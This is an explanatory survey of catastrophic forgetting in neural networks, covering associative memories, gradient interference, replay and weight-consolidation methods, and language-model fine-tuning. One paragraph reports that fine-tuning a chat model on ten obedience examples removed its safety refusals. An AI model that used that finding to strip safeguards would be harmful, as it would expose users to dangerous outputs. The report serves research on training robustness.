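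A single well-chosen decay rate would keep five times as many, provided that the weights could take hundreds of values. But its newest pattern would have a signal of only 4.5 standard deviations, compared with about 260 for the row of beakers. The gradual decline therefore gives up some old patterns in exchange for recent ones that survive badly damaged cues. (These figures treat the liquid levels as exact numbers, and coarser levels would add noise.)

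### What a moving window costs

None of these methods of forgetting lets the same weights hold more patterns at once. Mézard and colleagues proved this for nearly perfect recall in their model, where storing a fixed number of patterns at equal strength, and no others, gives the highest capacity of any weighting by age. Decay gives a lower capacity because it stores recent patterns more strongly than necessary and keeps traces of patterns too weak to recall. At the best decay rate, those traces still produce 37% of the crosstalk variance.

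With λ near its best value, a network of 1,000 units that starts blank can recall every pattern until it has stored about 67. After that, the number it can recall falls towards a long-run value of about 50. The ordinary outer-product rule would be better for a fixed set of 100 patterns, since a network using it could recall them all. After 10,000 patterns, however, that network would recall none, while the decaying memory would still recall roughly the last 50.

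## How overlap causes forgetting in networks trained by gradient descent

In a memory with decaying weights, the designer sets how fast old patterns are lost. A network trained by gradient descent can lose them much faster, and long before it reaches its storage capacity. Gradient descent changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the current examples. Once the training data no longer include the old examples, nothing in this procedure prevents these changes from erasing what the network learned from them.

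### The first experiments

McCloskey and Cohen's network had a hidden layer between its inputs and outputs and learned by backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each weight in a layered network affects the error. The first training set contained the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1, such as 1 + 7 and 7 + 1, and the second the 17 that include a 2. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, the score on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five trials on the second, and to 1% after five more. The network at first even got 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 wrong, although they were in both sets.

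Their other experiment copied a 1959 study of human memory by Barnes and Underwood. People learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then gradually forgot these pairs as they learned a new adjective for each syllable. The network received each syllable together with a code for the list, so the two lists had similar inputs but required different answers. It forgot the first list abruptly, and its answers for that list came to resemble the new adjectives. When it trained on both lists together, it learned all the pairs. Its weights could therefore store both lists, and it forgot the first because training on the second overwrote it.

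*Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) tested whether similar networks could model how people recognise things they have studied. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. They also had trouble telling studied items from unstudied ones, and more learning often made this worse. One likely reason is that these networks learned to reproduce their inputs, and a network that can copy many patterns may also copy patterns it has never seen. Similarly, an overfull Willshaw memory accepts patterns that were never stored. Ratcliff tried several changes, including starting with a previously trained network, but none solved both problems.

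These studies counted an item as forgotten if any output unit was more than 0.5 from its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured savings, which is how quickly a network relearns items it seems to have forgotten. Networks that failed the stricter test often relearned the old items very quickly, although later work found cases where they did not.

The savings measure also works for animals. In one experiment, rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They adjusted to the second change no faster than to the first, so they showed no savings from their original training. Rats that had learned both delays together could later switch between them quickly.

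### French's sharper hidden codes

French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, attributed the forgetting to overlap between the hidden layer's codes for different inputs. French calculated the activation overlap of two codes by taking the smaller of the two activations at each hidden unit and averaging these values over all the units. For example, the codes (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) have an activation overlap of (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3.

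To reduce this overlap, French sharpened the codes during training. At each step, the most active hidden units moved 20% closer to 1, the others moved 20% closer to 0, and the network adjusted its incoming weights to match. A network with eight hidden units learned 11 associations and then one more. French counted the training cycles it needed to relearn one of the original 11, averaged over 20 runs:

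| Units sharpened | Cycles to relearn |
|---|---|
| 0 | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

One active unit out of eight allows only 8 different codes, too few for 11 associations, while two active units allow 28. French suggested sharpening either the fewest units that give enough codes or about log n of the n hidden units. The logarithmic rule came from Willshaw's work on crosstalk and matches the best coding level for a sparse memory.

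The table shows savings in relearning. The network usually did very badly when French first retested an old association, so sharpening mainly made the lost associations quicker to relearn. French also expected sharpening to weaken the network's ability to generalise to new inputs.

### How one update changes an old answer

The effect of a single update explains why overlap matters. Let e be the network's error on a new example, the target minus the output. Let g be the gradient of the output, a list of how much the output would change for a small change in each weight. One step of gradient descent on the squared error changes the weights by η·e·g_new, where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the output for an old example then changes by

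η·e·(g_old · g_new)

The old answer therefore changes in proportion to the new error and to the inner product of the two gradients. In a single linear layer, each gradient is the key, so for keys of length 1 the inner product is their overlap. In this case the formula is exact for steps of any size, and at η = 1 it gives the delta rule.

In a network with several layers, each layer adds a term to the inner product. This term is the similarity between the activities entering the layer multiplied by the similarity between the signals backpropagated to it. If either similarity is zero, the layer adds no interference.

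French's activation overlap can understate the interference between two codes. The two example codes have an activation overlap of only 0.3, but their normalised overlap is 0.99 because nearly all the activity in both is in the same unit. Updating the output weights for one code would change the other code's output about as much as its own. Activation overlap is more useful as an average over many codes than for predicting interference between a single pair.

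Suppose a linear network outputs one number, whose sign is its answer, and has learned to output +1 for an old key. A new key has an overlap of 0.3 with the old one, so the network outputs 0.3 for the new key before training on it. If the correct answer is −1, the error is −1.3, and correcting it fully changes the old key's output by 0.3 × (−1.3) = −0.39, from 1 to 0.61. If the correct answer is +1, the error is 0.7, and the old key's output rises to 1.21, which still has the right sign.

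Several new items can do much more damage. Suppose every pair of keys, old or new, has an overlap of 0.3, and the network trains on the new items alone until it gets them all exactly right. The old output, which started at 1, becomes:

| New items | All answers −1 | Half −1, half +1 | All answers +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | – | 1.21 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 1.44 |
| 8 | −0.01 | 0.77 | 1.54 |

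Training on eight new items that all have the opposite answer is enough to reverse the old answer. When the new items have mixed answers, their errors partly cancel and the network keeps the old answer. The nine keys are linearly independent, so a network trained on all nine together could return every answer correctly.

### Similar inputs with the same or different answers

The effect of similarity depends on the answers. For a single new item, the old output changes from 1 to:

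| Overlap of the keys | Same answer | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | −0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

The most similar tasks therefore do not always cause the most forgetting. If the answers conflict, the damage grows with overlap and is greatest for identical keys. If they agree, the disturbance is largest at an overlap of 0.5 and disappears for identical keys, because the network already gives the right output. Learning a new item with the same answer can also improve the output for an old one, which is an example of transfer. If the network had learned the old item only halfway, with an output of 0.5, learning a new item with the same answer and an overlap of 0.3 would raise the old item's output to about 0.76.

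Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, extends the calculation from single items to whole tasks. It covers networks with fixed features, where only a final linear layer learns. If the network had learned the old task perfectly, its forgetting is exactly

½·ΔᵀΣΔ

where Δ is the change in the weights and Σ is the average outer product of each old feature vector with itself. Störk calls this the interference energy. It equals half the average squared change in the old outputs, so in the example with one new item and opposite answers it is half of 0.39², or 0.076.

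When a network's features also change, forgetting still equals half the average squared change in the old outputs, but the old features no longer predict forgetting well. In Störk's tests of deep networks, the correlation between the forgetting predicted from fixed features and the actual forgetting fell to about 0.4.

The interference energy is zero if the two tasks use features in orthogonal directions, which Störk calls disjoint supports. But a network can avoid forgetting even when keys overlap. In the example with an overlap of 0.3, the network could learn the new answer by changing its weights only along the part of the new key that is orthogonal to the old one. Plain gradient descent instead changes them along the whole new key. In 1990, Kortge proposed an early alternative rule that based weight changes on the part of an input that the network could not yet reproduce.

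Some forgetting is unavoidable if the tasks share a direction and require different weights along it. For example, the correct answer for the same picture might be +1 in one task and −1 in the other. A network with a single output cannot give both answers, even if it trains on both tasks together, unless its input also identifies the task.

### Measuring conflict between tasks

Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, derived a formula that separates the similarity of two tasks' inputs from the agreement of their answers. In its simplest form, it describes very wide networks whose hidden layers stay fixed and whose output weights change as little as possible:

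forgetting = 2(γ_RF − γ_rule)

Forgetting here is the squared error on the first task's training examples after the network learns the second, relative to the size of the targets. A task's rule is the set of output weights the network would learn from that task alone. γ_RF, the relevant-feature similarity, measures how much the rules depend on input directions that the tasks share. γ_rule measures how well the rules agree along those directions.

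For the two keys with an overlap of 0.3, γ_RF is 0.049 whatever the answers are, while γ_rule is 0.027 if the answers agree and −0.027 if they conflict. The formula therefore gives a forgetting of 0.044 if they agree and 0.152 if they conflict, which are the squares of the changes of 0.21 and 0.39 calculated earlier. A measure of input similarity that ignores the answers is 0.09 in both cases, so it can't be used to predict this difference in forgetting.

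Shan and colleagues tested the formula on photographs with arbitrary labels. They varied how many photographs two tasks shared, how many of those mattered to the answers, and how many changed label. Forgetting matched the formula and did not depend on input similarity alone.

The comparison between similar and dissimilar tasks can change over a longer sequence. In sequences with little conflict, forgetting rose quickly and then levelled off when the tasks were similar, but built up slowly when they were dissimilar. In the example Shan and colleagues show, the dissimilar tasks eventually caused more forgetting. A test after only two tasks may therefore miss most of the forgetting that dissimilar tasks cause.

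### Separate outputs for each task

A network can also share its hidden layers across tasks but have separate output weights for each task. It can then give different answers to the same input, provided the current task is identified. Shan and colleagues found three patterns of behaviour, depending on the load M/N, which here is the number of training examples per task divided by the number of hidden units.

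- **Load below 1.** The new output weights can fit the second task by themselves. The hidden layer does not need to change, so the network forgets nothing.
- **Load between 1 and 1/s².** Here s measures the overall similarity of the tasks, from −1 to 1. The hidden layer changes, but only in ways that leave the first task's answers intact. The network fits all the new training examples but fails completely on other examples of the second task.
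- **Load above 1/s².** The network generalises on the second task but forgets part of the first.

The upper boundary is a load of 1.4 for fairly similar tasks (s = 0.84) and 3.7 for less similar ones (s = 0.52). If s is negative, the network stays in the middle pattern at every load above 1. Testing only the old task would make this pattern look like a success, even though earlier learning has prevented the network from learning anything general from the new task. These results are for two tasks, one hidden layer and a very strong penalty on changes to the hidden weights.

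### Features that rotate or shrink

Hidden layers usually change during training. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe forgetting in terms of features, the patterns or concepts that a layer represents, such as curvature in an image. They treat each feature as a vector of activity whose direction identifies the feature and whose length gives its strength. New training can rotate the vector or change its length.

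Either change can make a feature harder to separate from the others. Masip and colleagues measure this with allocated capacity, which for feature i is

C_i = (φ_i·φ_i)² / [(φ_i·φ_1)² + (φ_i·φ_2)² + …]

where φ_i is its vector and the sum includes the feature itself. Capacity is 1 if no other feature overlaps with it. Two features of length 1 and overlap 0.3 each have a capacity of 0.92. If training rotates one until the overlap is 0.9, both capacities fall to 0.55. If one instead shrinks to half its length, its own capacity falls to 0.74.

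A feature can also keep its full capacity but become unreadable because later layers are still tuned to its old direction or strength. Retraining those layers can correct this readout misalignment, but lost capacity is generally permanent.

In a toy network with known features, forgetting was worst when all the features were active in every task but each task needed only some of them. With one layer and separate features for each task, the old features received no updates, though weight decay, a common training method that gradually shrinks weights, could still make them fade. Masip and colleagues use this to explain why several earlier studies found the most forgetting at intermediate task similarity. Tasks of intermediate similarity share features but use them differently, whereas very similar tasks use the same features in the same way and very different tasks use different features.

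The two studies found opposite effects of network depth on forgetting. Shan and colleagues compared networks with one to nine hidden layers on standard image benchmarks, and forgetting after the second task always fell with depth. Over longer sequences of tasks, deeper networks forgot more slowly, but the eventual level of forgetting varied much less with depth. Masip and colleagues found that adding layers to their toy network made forgetting worse, even when the tasks used separate features.

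The type of layer may explain part of the difference. Shan and colleagues used networks with nonlinear layers, and greater depth reduced the relevant-feature similarity between tasks. Masip and colleagues added only linear layers, which gave training more places to disturb a feature without letting the network compute anything new.

The researchers also studied a Vision Transformer (an image network) that learned five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes in sequence, with separate outputs for each pair. They tracked the five most important features for each pair using a crosscoder, a tool that finds matching features in different versions of a network. These features mostly faded rather than overlapping more. When the researchers rebuilt the output weights to match the changed features, accuracy recovered for the first pair but only slightly for the others. This suggests that most of the loss probably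 didn't come from a mismatch between the features and the output weights, though the study was small and a crosscoder finds features only approximately.

### Hidden and lost knowledge in language models

Large language models are often trained further after pretraining, to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or learn new facts. If performance then drops, the model may have lost knowledge, or it may only have stopped using that knowledge correctly. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) named the second case spurious forgetting.

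In one experiment, a model was pretrained on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught to answer questions about them. It was then trained on information about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this new training, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To find out what the model still knew, they briefly retrained copies of it on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. The retraining could remind the model how to answer but could not supply the facts in the test. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% for the model at step 150 and to 96% for the model at the end of training, when its ordinary accuracy was only about 20%. It had therefore lost about 4% of the facts, although it failed on 80% of the questions. (The ordinary score checked only the first token of each answer, while the recovery score required the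 whole answer to match.)

Safety training can seem to disappear just as quickly. Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMa-2-7B-Chat on ten examples designed to make it completely obedient, and its safety score on a set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals raised the score back to about 99%. This recovery is weaker evidence that the original training had survived, because ten refusals might also teach refusal to a model that had never learned it. When they trained LLaMa-3-8B-Instruct on a sequence of eight tasks, its accuracy on earlier tasks sometimes fell to zero and then rose again as training continued.

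Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, offer an explanation based on key overlap. They pretrained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose facts had different sets of possible answers, such as different home cities. They then taught it about new people whose answers all came from B's set. Recall of A's facts collapsed, then partly recovered even though A never reappeared in training, and later declined slowly. When the new answers came from both sets, recall of A's facts declined slowly from the start.

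The simplified model is an associative memory in which every pair of keys has about the same overlap, as in the table of several new items. When the new answers all come from one set, their errors are similar and shift every old representation in the same direction. The model then favours B's answers even for questions about A, but the differences between A's facts remain largely intact. When the new answers are mixed, most of this shift cancels.

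The recovery comes from normalisation, a standard step in these models that rescales each representation to a fixed length. As the shared shift grows, normalisation shrinks the part of the representation that identifies the individual fact. This initially reduces the error on the new facts, because the model has not yet learned them individually. Once it has, the shift makes them harder to distinguish too, so further training reduces the shift and the model recalls A's facts again. Small changes specific to each fact also accumulate and cause the later decline. In the trained transformer, subtracting the average change in the output scores removed the collapse and left only this slow decline.

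Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on real text. They measured how well it retained facts it could already recall while it learned new ones with different answers. When the new facts were random details about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones, then recovered, and then slowly declined. With four times as many new people, the collapse was deeper and lasted longer.

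When the new facts concerned the manufacturers of real products, recall of the old facts did not recover with continued training. Removing the strongest direction from the change to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Much of the apparent loss was therefore still reversible. The edit also reduced recall of the new facts. However, once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had when it was equally accurate on the new ones.

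### Pretraining and network size

Earlier training can make each update smaller by reducing the new error e. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* describes work by McRae and Hetherington, who pretrained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain. Later learning from the same domain no longer caused catastrophic interference, because new examples followed regularities the network had already learned and so required only small changes. Pretraining also made the hidden codes overlap less.

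This protection depends on the new material following a pattern. Knowledge of other people does not help a model predict an invented person's randomly chosen home city. Ratcliff's network still had the original problems even with earlier training, and the collapse in OLMo shows that pretraining on a large amount of text does not prevent them either.

Regularities can also make forgetting last longer. Palit and colleagues suggest that the type of product partly predicted its manufacturer, so the shared shift kept helping with the new facts and training never reversed it. The two sets of new facts also differed in other ways, so this explanation is uncertain.

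As in simpler associative memories, a larger network reduces chance overlaps between keys but not the overlap from a shared component. If each task has its own outputs, a network with more hidden units than examples can learn a new task without changing its hidden layer. Extra width is not enough to prevent forgetting when tasks share outputs. The formula for conflict between tasks, which assumes unlimited width, still predicts some forgetting whenever the tasks' rules conflict.

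## Replaying old patterns during new learning

A network can lose old patterns while learning new ones, even when its weights have room for both. McCallum (2007), in *Catastrophic Forgetting and the Pseudorehearsal Solution in Hopfield Networks*, trained a 100-unit Hopfield network with the delta rule until it held 90 random patterns. After the network learned ten more, only about five patterns were stable. When training on new patterns also included all the earlier ones, the network kept nearly all of them until it held about 160. Researchers call this remedy replay, or rehearsal.

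### Why old examples protect old answers

Training on new examples alone changes an old answer in proportion to the new error and the overlap between the two gradients. With replay, the old example's own error also enters the gradient. After one small step, the old output changes by

η·[e_new·(g_old · g_new) + e_old·(g_old · g_old)]

The second term is zero while the old answer is still correct. Once new learning moves that answer away from its target, the term pushes it back.

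The two-key memory with an overlap of 0.5 shows the effect. It has stored the first pair and now corrects its errors on one pair at a time:

| Update | Pair corrected | Output for q₁ | Output for q₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | second | 0.75v₁ + 0.5v₂ | v₂ |
| 2 | first (replay) | v₁ | 0.125v₁ + 0.75v₂ |
| 3 | second | 0.94v₁ + 0.125v₂ | v₂ |
| 4 | first (replay) | v₁ | 0.03v₁ + 0.94v₂ |

Training on the second pair alone changes nothing after update 1, because that pair then has no error left. With replay, each update halves the remaining error and brings the memory closer to the exact solution for both pairs. Four more updates bring the error below 0.05. At an overlap of 0.9, each update removes only a tenth of the remaining error, and the memory needs 31 updates to reach that level. If the keys are identical but the values differ, the memory switches between the two values forever.

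Replaying one old example can also protect others that resemble it. Suppose a linear network trains on one new key while replaying one old key, and every old key has an overlap of c with the new one. The change in the output for an old key that is not in the replay is then

(1 − s)/(1 − c²)

times what it would have been without replay, where s is that key's overlap with the replayed one. At c = 0.3, the factor is 0.11 if s is 0.9, but 0.77 if s is 0.3. If s is 0, the factor is 1.10, so replay makes the damage slightly worse. A small sample can therefore protect common kinds of examples while leaving unusual ones exposed.

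### A small buffer of real examples

The simplest form of replay keeps some old training examples in a buffer. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, tested this on language models that learned 5 or 15 tasks in sequence. The buffer held 2% of each task's training data. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the average scores after the last task were:

| Training method | 5 classification tasks | 15 mixed tasks | 15 text-generation tasks |
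|---|---|---|---|
| New task only | 47.2 | 36.0 | 8.2 |
| Replay at fixed intervals | 65.1 | 64.5 | 34.7 |
| FOREVER | 72.9 | 69.4 | 42.1 |
| All tasks together | 77.4 | 77.8 | 48.2 |

Replaying the buffer at fixed intervals closed about 60% to 70% of the gap between training on each new task alone and training on all the tasks together. FOREVER closed 80% to 85%.

FOREVER schedules replay by how much the model's weights have changed, because the same number of training steps can change them a little or a lot. It adds up the size of every weight update and defines a "day" as the total change over the first 24 steps of a task. Replay takes place after 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 of these days, a spacing borrowed from research on human forgetting.

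The scores do not show how much the timing of replay matters by itself, because FOREVER also penalises changes to the weights during replay, more strongly when the weights are changing quickly. Another method inspired by human forgetting curves scored only 1.2 points lower than FOREVER on average.

### Random inputs in place of stored ones

A buffer is impossible if nobody kept the old data. In 1995, Anthony Robins proposed pseudorehearsal, which needs only the trained network:

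1. Feed random inputs to the network before the new training begins.
2. Record its outputs. Each input and its output form a "pseudoitem".
3. Train on the new examples and the pseudoitems together.

The pseudoitems preserve the network's behavior, regardless of which examples it learned from. The method already worked well in practice when Frean and Robins (1999) began to analyze it formally in *Catastrophic forgetting in simple networks*.

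A linear network shows how pseudoitems with random inputs can reduce forgetting. Suppose each input unit is 1 or 0 with equal probability. Any two inputs then have an overlap of about 0.5, because they share the same average activity. The network has learned to output +1 for an old key and must now output −1 for a new one. Training on the new key alone lowers the old output to 0.25. Adding eight pseudoitems to the training lowers it only to 0.85, because they limit changes in the network's response to the component that the inputs share.

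If the inputs were +1 or −1 instead, random ones would be nearly orthogonal to the old and new keys, so they would give little protection even if those keys overlapped each other. Random inputs therefore protect old memories only if they resemble the real inputs in whatever way causes the interference.

### Replaying the stable states of a Hopfield network

Robins and McCallum extended pseudorehearsal to Hopfield networks in 1998. Applying the original procedure directly caused more forgetting than using no pseudorehearsal. That procedure recorded the network's first step from each random state, but a Hopfield network stores memories as stable states, where it comes to rest. Robins and McCallum therefore let the network settle from each random state and replayed the stable states it reached.

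The test used a network of 64 units and 64 letters and numbers, each drawn on an 8 × 8 grid. The network first learned 44 of these characters together, then the other 20 one at a time. After each addition, 256 random starts supplied a new set of states to replay.

Pseudorehearsal prevented the sudden loss that otherwise followed the first few additions. In 2007, McCallum repeated the experiment with a simpler learning rule. Pseudorehearsal made forgetting gradual, but at the end only about 20 characters were stable, including about 15 of the 20 added later and only 5 of the original 44.

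The random starts reached only about half of the stable characters. They also reached many spurious states, which match no stored pattern. When McCallum removed all the real characters from the replay, the spurious states alone still protected against forgetting.

A network with three stored patterns helps to explain this. Each of its four spurious states (not counting their sign-reversed copies) is a majority vote among the three patterns, and in three of the four, one pattern's signs are reversed before the vote. A majority vote among three of these spurious states can return one of the original patterns, so the spurious states contain information about what the network learned.

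Spurious states can also do harm. Training with noisy copies of a pattern widens the range of cues that lead to it. McCallum added noise to new patterns but not to the replayed old states, because noise would have made the spurious states strong enough to override the real ones. A later version added a test that was meant to distinguish real patterns from spurious ones by comparing the high-energy and low-energy parts of the network. When this test was used to choose what to replay, the network could hold about 30 random patterns in 100 units.

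Replay also requires a learning rule that responds to errors. Under the outer-product rule, presenting every pattern again only doubles every weight, which leaves recall unchanged.

Even replaying every real pattern cannot prevent overload. In the 100-unit network that held about 160 patterns, training time rose steeply as the memory filled. Eventually each block of five new patterns needed the maximum of 4,000 passes through the data, and then recall of old and new patterns failed at the same time. Gardner's limit for 100 units is 200 patterns, and no replay schedule can exceed it.

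### Language models that generate their own replay

Generative replay uses a model of the old data to produce realistic examples instead of random inputs. Many systems need a separate network for this, but a language model already generates text similar to its training data.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, first demonstrated this with a small model that learned four tasks in sequence: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. Under ordinary training, each new task destroyed the model's accuracy on the earlier ones. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and used it to generate problems and answers from the earlier tasks for replay. This eliminated the forgetting without storing any examples.

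They then pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of general text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Replaying text the model had generated prevented forgetting as well as replaying real pretraining data did.

The replayed text can enter the training in two ways. The model can learn to predict the actual next token, as in ordinary training, or it can learn to match the probabilities that the frozen copy gives to every possible next token. The second method minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

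KL(P‖Q) = Σ P·ln(P/Q)

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. With self-generated text, both methods push the weights in the same direction on average, but matching all the probabilities gives a less noisy signal.

The choice of training objective matters more when the replayed text is not from the model's original training data. Marek and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured forgetting with three tests of science and general knowledge. The model's original training data is not public, so they replayed text collected for another model. Training the model to predict the next token of this text increased forgetting, possibly because it had to learn unfamiliar text as well as Verilog. Training it to match the frozen copy's probabilities on the same text almost eliminated forgetting.

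Text generated by the model itself worked equally well with this second method. Given only the marker that begins a sequence, the model produced text that resembled pretraining data, including Python code, a medical trial report and a discussion of Cinderella.

Replay adds computation to each training step. The default setting here used one replayed sequence for every four new ones. Replay can still save time overall because it permits a higher learning rate. Without replay, a low learning rate reduces forgetting, but the number of steps needed grows in inverse proportion to the rate.

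Self-generated text may also omit rare knowledge. If a fact appears in one of every million sequences a model generates, a replay set of 100,000 sequences has only about a 10% chance of including it. Marek and colleagues mostly measured average prediction error and otherwise used general benchmarks, so their tests could easily miss the loss of such facts.

### Models with no spare capacity

Marek and colleagues also found that replay could not always prevent forgetting. They pretrained models with 6 million parameters on English text and then taught them Spanish, using self-generated replay to protect their English. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

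With a weak replay penalty, every model reached the target for Spanish, but the heavily trained ones forgot a lot of English. Those models kept more English with a strong penalty, but failed to reach the Spanish target even after 100 passes through the Spanish data.

Marek and colleagues attribute this to limited storage. They cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which would give these models only about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. In a second test, they trained models of different sizes to the same level of performance in English, and the larger ones forgot less. This evidence is indirect because they did not measure how much information each model stored.

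This is the language-model counterpart of overload. A nearly full Hopfield network that replays every pattern eventually fails on both old and new patterns. Here, the replay penalty controls how the loss is divided between old and new tasks. The result may matter in practice because developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheaper to run. But nearly all the experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters and only one new task.

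### Learning from the model's own answers

Some methods reduce forgetting without any examples of old tasks. They train a model on its own answers to the new task.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two common ways to train an existing model further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers from another source. In on-policy reinforcement learning, training makes rewarded answers more likely. "On-policy" means that the current version of the model generates the answers.

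In one study, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, then tested it on six older benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left the older scores almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar scores on the new tasks, but only with substantial forgetting.

Their explanation is that a task often has many correct answers, and on-policy training favours those closest to what the model already does. Suppose a model shown a picture of an even digit can answer with any even digit and be correct. For a picture of a 4, it initially gives a probability of 0.5 to "4", 0.1 to "0" and 0.4 to odd digits. The smallest change that makes it always correct is to drop the odd digits and keep the ratio between "4" and "0". The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is 0.51. Supervised training on the label "0"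 would also make the model always correct, but with a divergence of 2.30.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea on a small network with a similar digit task. The divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with at most 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. They measured the divergence in the opposite direction from the example, which predicted forgetting slightly better. In language models, the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation. When they chose the labels that required the smallest divergence, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

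Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the usual penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference in most cases, so the penalty was not the main cause of the advantage. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning also forgot much less if they generated new training answers at the start of every pass through the data, which takes less computation than generating them at every step.

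Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers. Self-distillation avoids this need by using one model as both teacher and student. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the teacher receives a question and an example answer, while the student receives only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's.

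On a tool-use task, the model solved 42% of the problems without examples and 100% when given the examples. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained directly on the same examples. When one model learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in sequence, self-distillation preserved each skill, while supervised fine-tuning made the model worse at each skill as it started learning the next. Self-distillation requires a model that can learn from an example in its prompt, so it may not suit weaker models.

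*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) provides evidence that fresh answers matter. The teacher in this study could see feedback, such as error messages from a failed program. Training on the student's current answers balanced learning and forgetting better than a standard reinforcement learning method did. With ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed set of the teacher's answers, the student learned less and forgot more.

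### Doubts about the explanation

One of Chen and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with the idea that a small divergence from the original model is enough to limit forgetting. They had the original model answer the training questions, kept only the correct answers, and fine-tuned the model on them. In theory, this selection gives the distribution of correct answers closest to the original model's, so it should cause little forgetting. In their experiments, it caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning did for a similar gain on the new task. Training repeatedly on a limited set of answers may have taught the model those particular answers instead of the whole distribution, but this needs testing.

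The advantage of on-policy training also depends on the model's starting point. Chen and colleagues simulated learning with bell curves and measured how much of the old and new targets the model's distribution covered. With a single curve, the equivalent of reinforcement learning lost 0.70 of its coverage of the old target, slightly more than the 0.64 lost by the equivalent of supervised training. When the model had a separate curve for the new task, reinforcement learning left the old curve almost intact, while supervised training lost 0.12 of its coverage. Chen and colleagues argue that the second case is closer to a real language model, which can already produce many kinds of answers.

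Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal acknowledge that they cannot explain how a larger divergence on a new task damages unrelated abilities. One possible explanation, based on the formula for a single update, is that answers to which the model already assigns high probability produce smaller errors and so change the shared weights less. But by the same formula, the damage also depends on how much the old and new gradients overlap, which the divergence on the new task does not measure.

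Later results are also mixed. *iSDFT* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which on-policy self-distillation increased forgetting when a model continued to learn new tasks. It concludes that training a model on its own answers does not by itself guarantee that it keeps its older abilities.

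## Limiting which weights new learning can change

Replay corrects old answers after new learning has disturbed them. Other methods try to prevent the disturbance by limiting which weights training can change, or the directions in which it can change them. Most work without old examples, though many store some other record of earlier tasks.

### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) slows learning in the weights that matter most to earlier tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, modelled it on the way brains seem to stabilise the synapses that hold a learned skill. After a network learns task A, EWC records the value u_i of each weight and an estimate F_i of its importance. The network then learns task B by minimising

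L_B + (λ/2)·Σ F_i(w_i − u_i)²

where L_B is the error on task B, w_i is the current value of weight i, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Each term acts like a spring that pulls a weight back to its old value, and more important weights have stiffer springs.

The penalty takes the place of task A's data. In principle, a probability distribution over all possible weights captures all the information in those data about the weights. That distribution is too complex to calculate, so EWC approximates it with a bell curve centred on the old weights and treats the weights as independent. F_i, a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the network's answer with respect to weight i. Near a minimum of task A's error, it estimates how sharply that error would rise if the weight changed.

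EWC can fail to prevent forgetting because it treats the weights as independent. For a linear network with squared error, a penalty using the full Fisher matrix equals λ times Störk's interference energy, ½ΔᵀΣΔ, which measures forgetting exactly, but EWC keeps only the diagonal of Σ. The diagonal is enough when, for example, the network outputs +1 for the old key (1, 0) and must learn to output −1 for a new key with an overlap of 0.5. The importances are 1 and 0, so a strong penalty holds the first weight in place, the network learns the new answer with the second, and the old output stays at 1.

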